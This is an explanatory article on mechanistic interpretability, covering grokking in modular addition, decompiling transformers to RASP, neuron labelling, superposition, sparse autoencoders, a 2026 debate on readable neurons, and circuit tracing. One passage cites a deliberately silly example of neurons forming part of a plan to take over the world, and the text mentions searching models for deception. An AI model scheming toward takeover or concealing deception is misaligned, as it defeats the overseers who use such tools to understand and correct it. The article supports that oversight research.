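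Until step 1,400, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary training and test errors hardly changed, but its error began to fall when it was restricted to those frequencies and rose when they were removed. The network was building the general algorithm and increasingly relying on it, but the memorised solution still interfered with its answers to new questions. From step 9,400 to about 14,000, after the algorithm had formed, weight decay removed the memorised solution, which needed larger weights, and test accuracy rose sharply.

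The network generalised straight away when trained on 60% or more of the questions, but had not generalised after 40,000 steps when trained on 10% or 20%. It never generalised without weight decay or similar regularisation.

Copies of the network saved during training revealed a whole memorising solution that later disappeared, which partly addresses the earlier worry that finished weights don't record which effects shaped them. However, the researchers knew which five frequencies to track with the two measures only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would happen.

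### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points. Each network used the same algorithm, but with a different set of three or four frequencies. The algorithm also appeared in every network they trained with weight decay that went on to generalise, including some with two layers and some with other moduli. These results suggest but do not establish that modular addition has one solution that transformers tend to find.

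Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm for modular addition. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks answered perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The standard one used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Fixed attention can't multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, so the second network had to use a different algorithm.

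The network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3 o'clock. 11 + 7 also makes 6 after wrapping around the clock, but its midpoint lies in the direction of 9 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that make 6 lie on this one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The algorithm is named after pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices.

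Because each line has two ends, the network has to treat opposite directions alike, which an absolute value does. Neurons can produce one easily: one neuron passes on *x* when it is positive, another passes on −*x* when that is positive, and their sum is |*x*|. The midpoint also points at only half the angle of the sum. The approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* doubles it without multiplying the inputs together. The resulting scores are

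- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This makes the method weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. On the clock face, for example, 0 + 6 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint but different answers. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

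The two networks' answers are identical, so telling the algorithms apart requires other measurements. Zhong and colleagues defined two:

- **Gradient symmetricity.** They calculated how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the first number's embedding, and did the same for the second number. The measure is the average similarity of the two responses. The pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint, so it should respond to both in the same way. The pizza network scored 99.4% and the clock network 33.4%.
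- **Distance irrelevance.** They took the scores that the network gave to correct answers, and divided their average spread among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b* by their spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

They also isolated a single circle in the pizza network and compared both formulas with the resulting scores. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have taken the 75% as rough confirmation that it was right.

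Zhong and colleagues trained many networks, changing how freely attention could vary, to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with freer attention mostly learned the clock algorithm and those with more rigid attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary shifted so that the pizza algorithm was also learned with somewhat freer attention. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms at once, on different circles.

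Many of the networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy, only about 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and among deeper ones only 6% to 12% did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't explain most of these networks' algorithms. Researchers therefore can't identify a network's algorithm from its task, training data and perfect accuracy alone, even when the task is as simple as addition.

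### Turning a transformer into a program

Nanda and colleagues did most of their analysis by hand, which raises the question of whether a computer could do it. The idea is older than transformers. As Barez and colleagues recount, researchers in the 1990s extracted simple state machines from an earlier type of network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do something similar for small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose instructions match what the parts of a transformer can do. Their version has four main instructions:

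- *select* rates how relevant each earlier position is to the current one
- *aggregate* averages information over positions, using those ratings
- an *element-wise operation* transforms the information at each position separately, as a block of neurons does
- *project* turns the result into scores for the next token

The method first translates the whole transformer into a program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. The translation is exact provided that a fixed rescaling can replace the input-dependent rescaling that most transformers repeatedly apply to their running lists of numbers. The resulting program is accurate but unreadable, with 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string.

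The second stage shortens the program. An automatic search removes lines, replaces their outputs with constants, and checks that the answers still match the original network's. It then tries to swap the remaining tables of numbers for standard operations from a library, such as "choose the position just before this one". Huang and colleagues count the result as a success if it gives exactly the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs.

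The 16 million lines came down to three:

1. Average all the symbols so far, which gives each symbol's share of the string.
2. Use the shares as scores.
3. Predict the symbol with the highest score.

The program recovered from a network that copies lists with no repeated items has two main steps. It labels every item with the item before it, then looks for the item whose label matches the item it has just written. When copying 14, 23, 6, 9, for example, it writes 23, finds that 6 has the label 23, and writes 6 next.

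Another network had learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. This requires counting brackets, but averaging gives only proportions. The extracted program solves this by using the marker that begins every string. Each string has exactly one marker, so the marker's proportion is the proportion that a single symbol contributes. The program allows another opening bracket if the proportion of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's proportion.

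Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They expected short programs only from networks that also succeeded on the longer inputs, because earlier theoretical work had linked the two. For the algorithmic tasks, this is what they found:

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol, majority of bits, interleaved majorities, sorting, counting, three kinds of copying | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
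| Copying with repeated symbols, parity, binary addition | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages (rules about which strings are allowed) | 14 of 17 | 9 of 17 |

Some of the failures may be weak evidence against the method. The network for binary addition was right only half the time, even on inputs of the length it was trained on, so it had not learned a general algorithm that could be recovered.

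The method also produced no program for five formal-language networks that were 100% accurate at every length, because a fixed rescaling could not replace the variable one. One of these networks handled brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked on the networks for depths of two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues regard failure on networks that don't generalise as a finding about those networks, but these five cases show that failure can also come from the method's assumptions.

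Another six networks were almost perfect at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. Huang and colleagues tried again to decompile them, this time requiring a match only on the shorter inputs, and succeeded with three. For the other three, removing the variable rescaling left almost no matching answers. A network can therefore be almost perfect at the lengths it was trained on without yielding a short program.

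The successful programs were fairly stable. For the most-frequent-symbol task, ten networks with different random starting weights all produced the same program, although the search reduced them to seven different wiring diagrams. But two networks that copied strings in which no neighbouring symbols repeat produced different programs, much as with the clock and pizza algorithms. Under the 90% threshold, a "successful" program may also disagree with its network on one input in ten. That may be acceptable for learning the network's general method, but not for predicting its rare mistakes.

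### What made these cases tractable

In each case the researchers had chosen the task and could state it exactly. Nanda and colleagues could show a neuron's response to every possible input in a single 113-by-113 grid.

They also knew about Fourier transforms. Without that knowledge, they would have seen only columns of irregular numbers in the embedding. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends this approach to networks that multiply elements of mathematical groups, though other researchers have disputed its account of them. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no known algorithm of this kind to compare a network with. It instead measures how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights, and whether sines or cosines do. These measures track a network's progress towards generalising,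 but they don't give the steps of its calculation. Huang and colleagues also had existing theory to draw on. Theorists had already proposed short programs for several of their tasks, and their library contained many of the operations that such programs need.

The networks were also small, yet Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing theirs took a great deal of manual work. Making the individual weights simpler doesn't seem to help. The networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), whose weights could take only two or three values, learned similar Fourier-based algorithms for modular addition, but the extra noise made them, if anything, harder to interpret.

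Large language models lack all of these advantages. Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to one, and they think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole model trained on such varied text. They suggest that a model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, and language models do have attention heads that copy the way the program they extracted does. To find other such programs, researchers would have to start from parts of the model whose function they don't know, and they couldn't list all the model's possible inputs.

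## How do researchers find out what a part of a network does?

To find out what a neuron in a large language model does, researchers have to guess its role from a sample of inputs and then test the guess on other inputs.

### From examples to a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts or images and collect the inputs that activate the part most.
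2. Look for what these inputs have in common and propose a label, such as "French text".
3. Use the label to predict the part's activation on new inputs, and compare the predictions with the real values.
4. Intervene on the part and check that the output changes as the label implies. Raising the activation of a French neuron, for example, might make French words more likely.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the first three steps for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. They showed a newer model, GPT-4, a few passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with its activation on each token, and asked for a short label. Another model used only the label to guess the neuron's activation on every token of other passages. The label's score was essentially the correlation between the guesses and the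 real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Only 1.7% of the neurons had a label that scored above 0.7. That is a modest standard, because guesses with a correlation of 0.7 account for only about half of the variation (0.7² ≈ 0.5).

Labels based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can miss most of what it does. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on French legal documents and 3 on English ones. The strongest examples will all be French, so a label based on them, such as "French legal text", would leave out the English documents. If English legal documents are 50 times as common, they account for 15 times as much of the neuron's total activation as the French ones. Bills and colleagues therefore tested labels on random passages as well as strongly activating ones.

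### Starting from a concept

Researchers can also start with a concept and search for the part of the network that represents it. The simplest tool is a linear probe. As *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes it, a researcher runs the model on many texts about cats and averages the activations to get a direction that stands for "cat". In practice, researchers usually also need texts without cats for comparison.

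Probes show what information is present in a network. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether properties such as a sentence's length could be extracted from a layer's activations. But a property can be extractable even if no later part of the network uses it. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the property affects the output.

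Searching for the parts of a network that respond to a chosen concept also finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Someone studying the image model that identified fish by anglers' fingers might look for fins, find them, and never think to look for fingers. Collecting the images that most activate each part would be more likely to reveal the fingers, though most of the other parts would have nothing to do with fish. Labelling parts one by one also assumes that each part has a role simple enough to label.

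### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the image model InceptionV1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been *superposition*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it as a network representing more features than it has neurons, using directions nearly at right angles to one another. The features must be sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

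Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose that their activations can be negative and that they have to represent three features, each with its own direction:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the activations. To read a feature, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The readings are still positive only for the features that are present, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

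The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together. It makes individual neurons hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several features. The first neuron, for example, responds positively to A and negatively to both B and C. The directions in this example are far from perpendicular, but a layer with thousands of neurons can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

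Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but not lined up with the neurons. If one neuron's activation is *x* + *y* and another's is *x* − *y*, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons. *x* is then half the sum of the two activations, and *y* is half the difference.

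### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the reason neurons are hard to read, researchers can try to undo it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few items from a long list, often called a dictionary. It has two stages:

- encoder: *f* = max(0, *Ex* + *b*)
- decoder: *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *x* is the list of activations, and *f* is a longer list of numbers that are never negative, one for each dictionary item. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one item, so the decoder adds these directions together in the amounts given by *f*. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce

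loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalizes a large sum of the entries in *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The earlier example shows why the second term is needed. Suppose the dictionary contains only the directions A, B and C, and the activations are (1, 0). The autoencoder could describe them as one unit of A. It could also use two units of A plus one each of B and C, because B and C add up to (−1, 0). Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the short description and 0.4 for the long one, so training favours the short one.

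The penalty also makes the autoencoder tend to slightly understate how strongly a feature is present. With 0.95 units of A, the reconstruction error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095. The total is 0.0975, less than the 0.1 for a full unit. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries in *f*.

Researchers then label the dictionary items as they would label neurons, by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. This has revealed features that researchers missed when they studied only neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how autoencoders found extra curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had identified among the model's neurons. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

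Several faults make the dictionary hard to treat as a list of the network's real parts. Barez and colleagues include these:

- **Splitting.** A small dictionary might have one item for numbers, while a larger one has separate items for dates, prices and phone numbers. Nothing in the method says which size matches the divisions that the network itself uses.
- **Absorption.** Suppose a network represents both "begins with S" and "the word Sunday". On the word "Sunday", a correct description uses one unit of each, for a total of 2. If the two directions are at right angles, the autoencoder can instead learn a single direction halfway between them and use 1.41 units of it. This lowers the penalty, but now the item for "begins with S" is silent on "Sunday". Someone reading its label would expect it to be active there.
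- **Duplication.** Half a unit of each of two identical items costs the same as one unit of a single item, so the penalty does nothing to remove copies.
- **Instability.** Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different features.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe a network's activations accurately using few features. The same activations can have several such descriptions, so a low training loss can't show that its features match the quantities the network computes with. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that look meaningful.

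The practical results disappointed researchers too. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different dictionaries for the same model, and features with precise labels turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God", for example, might also respond to any text with a tone of awe. The dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection.

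### Are the neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense by themselves. Cammarata had helped to build the view he was criticizing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he co-authored the early research on InceptionV1's neurons and later launched OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

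Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron that responds to cats and cars. He looked again for something the images shared and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results are better evidence for his explanation than its fit with the original images, because a V-shape detector could be expected to respond to a pool table and a detector for cats and cars could not. He also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

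He explains most of the remaining cases by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. These inputs seemed unrelated until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

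Recursive generalization and superposition are opposite explanations for why meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated features together because they seldom occur at the same time. Under recursive generalization, the shared meanings are similar in some way that matters for the network's computation, even if people don't notice the similarity at first.

Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, a large language model whose weights are public. Each neuron in this model multiplies two quantities together, so its activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, with opposite effects on the rest of the network. A neuron can therefore have one job on the positive side of its range and another on the negative side. These sides are called *poles*. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,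 and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. If a neuron's two poles were independent in this respect, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those neurons would still have two different jobs.

Many people compared this figure with the 1.7% that Bills and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog *thezvi*, points out that the two aren't like for like. Other results show how much depends on the standard:

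| Network | What counted as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL in 2023 | An automatic label predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% of neurons |
| An ordinary transformer at Anthropic | A person can form a clear hypothesis about the neuron | 35% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, reread by Cammarata | One main meaning, judged with the help of modern AI tools | About 70% of 500 random neurons |
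| Qwen3-32B | One main job, often with small offshoots | About 90% of poles |

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the most informative because they describe the same weights. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 70% in 2026 therefore comes from better tools and a different standard. Chance explains very little of the gap, since a random sample of 500 would usually be within about four percentage points of the true share. Nobody has reported how Cammarata's new labels would score on the 2023 test. That score would help separate the effect of better labels from that of an easier standard.

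A network's design also affects how many of its neurons are readable. The 35% figure comes from Anthropic's research on SoLU, a replacement for the fixed rule that neurons apply to their totals. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* explains that SoLU raised the share of readable neurons to 60%, but may have done so partly by making other features even harder to find. Counting readable neurons would not reveal this.

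Some OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a historic moment. But Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the work on modular addition, called the work in the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

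The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Its history makes sense in retrospect, but nobody who knew only that it detects "iy" would predict a response to "do it yourself". A person using the neuron to monitor a model would have to know about each offshoot separately, just as if the meanings were unrelated. Cammarata's account would still be an advance in explaining why meanings share a neuron, but for predicting what the neuron will do, the number of facts a person needs matters more than whether those facts share an origin.

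Nanda is also concerned about completeness. Even if people can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Labels for single neurons would not reveal this, and GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons.

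Cammarata argues that each neuron a researcher understands limits what the neurons connected to it can be doing, much as a solved word in a crossword limits the words that cross it. Understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than searching for a vague concept such as deception among neurons that nobody understands. The strongest version of his claim is that reading neurons might be most of what the field needs, which he calls highly speculative. He also describes the audit as preliminary, with a technical companion paper still to come.

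Other research supports the more modest conclusion that small groups of neurons do identifiable work in at least some cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions of a model's computations are as sparse with neurons as with autoencoder features. This removes one reason for preferring autoencoders, though the few neurons in a description may each have more than one meaning. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands, for jobs such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons in some layer passed tests for being both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. The missing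 curve detectors suggest, however, that in other cases the useful unit is a direction spread over several neurons.

### What removing a part leaves open

Cammarata's essay also reports an intervention on Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Removing 18 neurons that seemed to concern the film changed its answer to "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons, compared with 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers.

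Comparing with random neurons is a sensible control, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that a group of neurons can pass this test without carrying the information its label suggests. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and then picked 12 neurons that had a strong effect when set to zero. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. The 12 neurons had a similar effect on new questions, so a researcher could reasonably label them neurons for capital cities.

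Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, this should have disturbed the answer, but the answer barely changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by only about 0.1. The model depended on this steady signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about any particular city.

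Yavuz also tried a version of the *Lion King* experiment on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The question was who killed the father of the film's main character. To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz took the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, and copied them into a run on the original question. All three models then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across all his two-step questions, the models switched to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and never when he used random neurons.

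These groups were more specific than the ones for capitals, since they had much less effect on other two-step questions. But part of their effect was general disruption, because copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer. The models also tend to give the intermediate answer when they fail a two-step question without any intervention. A switch from "Scar" to "Simba" may therefore show only that the second step failed, and many kinds of damage could cause that.

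Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group and found that the neurons did not act as a unit. In one of the models, four neurons were enough to switch the *Lion King* answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. His experiments are small, and he did not test the 18 neurons from the essay, which may behave differently. But removing one group and reporting one changed answer can't show whether the neurons act as a unit or whether smaller subsets would be enough.

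Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the reasoning behind removal experiments on a system that people already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, down to its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches). They ran three games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each as a behaviour. They then disabled the transistors one at a time and recorded which games still started.

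Disabling a transistor stopped all three games in a little under half of the cases, and had no effect in a similar number. Disabling any of the remaining transistors stopped only one or two games. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked might conclude that some of these were "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because the chip could not run that game without them but ran the others normally.

No transistor in the chip is specifically for *Donkey Kong*. The engineers designed the processor before the game existed, and its transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two binary digits. But different games use different combinations of the processor's instructions. If only one of three games needs a certain operation while it starts, disabling a transistor involved in that operation will stop only that game. The experiment correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, but the label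 "for *Donkey Kong*" comes from the choice of games. Testing a fourth game that used the same operation would show that the label is wrong.

Similarly, if removing a neuron stops a model from answering questions about French history, the neuron may represent France, or it may do something much more general that the other questions in the test did not need. On a causal-role account, the transistor does have a function relative to the capacity to run *Donkey Kong*, but someone who knew only that would not expect it to matter when the chip runs a spreadsheet. Testing more behaviours narrows the possibilities, and so does replacing activations with values from related inputs, as Yavuz did. In the chip's case, engineers can find out what the transistor does by following its wires and seeing that it is part of a circuit that adds.

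## How are the steps of a computation traced in a large language model?

The weights of a language model connect its parts, as wires do in a processor. Almost every part connects to almost every later part, but most of these connections don't matter for any given input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for finding the connections that do. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token.

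### Imitating the neurons

Blocks of neurons are hard to trace through because, under a neuron's fixed rule, doubling an input may double the output or change nothing. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this, since they describe the activations at one point in the network, not how a block turns its input into its output. A *transcoder* is a second network that takes the same input as the block and learns to produce the same output. It has many more units than the block has neurons, but keeps most of them at zero. Each unit is meant to stand for one feature, so researchers call the units features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as accurate and as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

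Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. For the third layer, the calculation is

- features: *a*₃ = J(*E*₃*x*₃)
- imitated output: *ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the running list of numbers at that layer, and J keeps any total above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ* and the block's real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

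Letting each feature write to several layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

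The largest transcoder, for the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every block of neurons with a transcoder of 10 million features and ran the resulting model on its own. Its top prediction matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test excluded the easiest cases.

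### Building the graph

A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain the model's outputs. The researchers therefore correct it for one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They substitute the transcoder's features for the neurons.
3. They add an *error term* wherever the features miss part of a block's output. If the block contributes 10 in some direction and the features supply 8, the error term is 2.
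4. They fix the attention at its recorded values, so that each head moves information between the same positions as before, and fix the model's rescaling of its running lists too.

The corrected version gives exactly the model's output on that prompt because the error terms correct every difference between the two. The match is therefore not evidence that the features work the way the model does.

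Once these values are fixed, one feature's effect on a later feature is just the earlier feature's activation times a constant weight. Suppose two features affect a third that makes the model say "Austin". A "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1 contributes 3. Error terms add 1, for a total of 6. "Texas" therefore supplies a third of the total, and the sixth that comes from error terms is unexplained.

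Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the next step is pruning. The program converts the inputs of each feature into shares, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and multiplies the shares along each path. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" accounts for 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% of the input to "say Austin". With *A* as the table of all the shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

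*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The program keeps the features with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and a five-hundredth of the connections. Ameisen and colleagues measure the cost with a *completeness* score, which is roughly how much of the input to the important features comes from sources still in the graph. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the trade-off was:

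| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person then labels the remaining features and groups those that play the same role on this prompt. For the acronym "DAG", three features that responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts could be grouped because only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

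### The capital of the state that contains Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its simplest example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

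The graph contains a two-step path in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which also activate the "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the "Texas" features.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the two-step path by intervening on the original model. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust either to suit the results.

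| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

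The last test used the California features from a run on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model named the capital of California. This is better evidence than Yavuz's switch from "Scar" to "Simba", which may only have meant that the model had failed at the second step. If the model were merely failing here, there would be no particular reason to expect the capital of California.

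The other interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. Once attention is fixed, changing one feature is almost certain to have a direct effect on the next, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the graph. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues to later features and to the answer. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an output, so the researchers usually set them to a negative multiple of their original values. The features therefore probably capture only part of each step.

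Ameisen and colleagues tested the method more broadly by removing each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence the graph assigned to a connection had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect. They also compared how a disturbance spread through the corrected substitute and the original model. The results were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

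The Dallas shortcut may be an artifact of the transcoder. A cross-layer feature can write to many later layers, so one "Dallas" feature could supply both "Texas" in an early layer and "Austin" in a later one, even if the model itself works out Austin from Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small logical model whose real steps were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this, because the one-step version needed fewer features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, though single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give very different explanations of the same behaviour. The "Sacramento" result supports the path through Texas, but it doesn't show that the model also uses the shortcut.

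### A rhyme chosen in advance

The method can also reveal unexpected steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to pick the rhyme when it reached the last word.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit", so the candidate words influence the whole line. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while activating "green" changed the final word only at the line break. The researchers found features for candidate words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always work this way or because the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

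### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these examples describe only a small fraction of what the model did.

Some of the rest is in the error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and no labels, so a path that reaches one stops there. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 80% of the input to the important features came from known sources, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to words in the prompt. The other 39% began in error terms. The second figure is lower because gaps accumulate over several steps. If 80% of the input is known at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% is known over both. With single-layer transcoders, only 37% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt.

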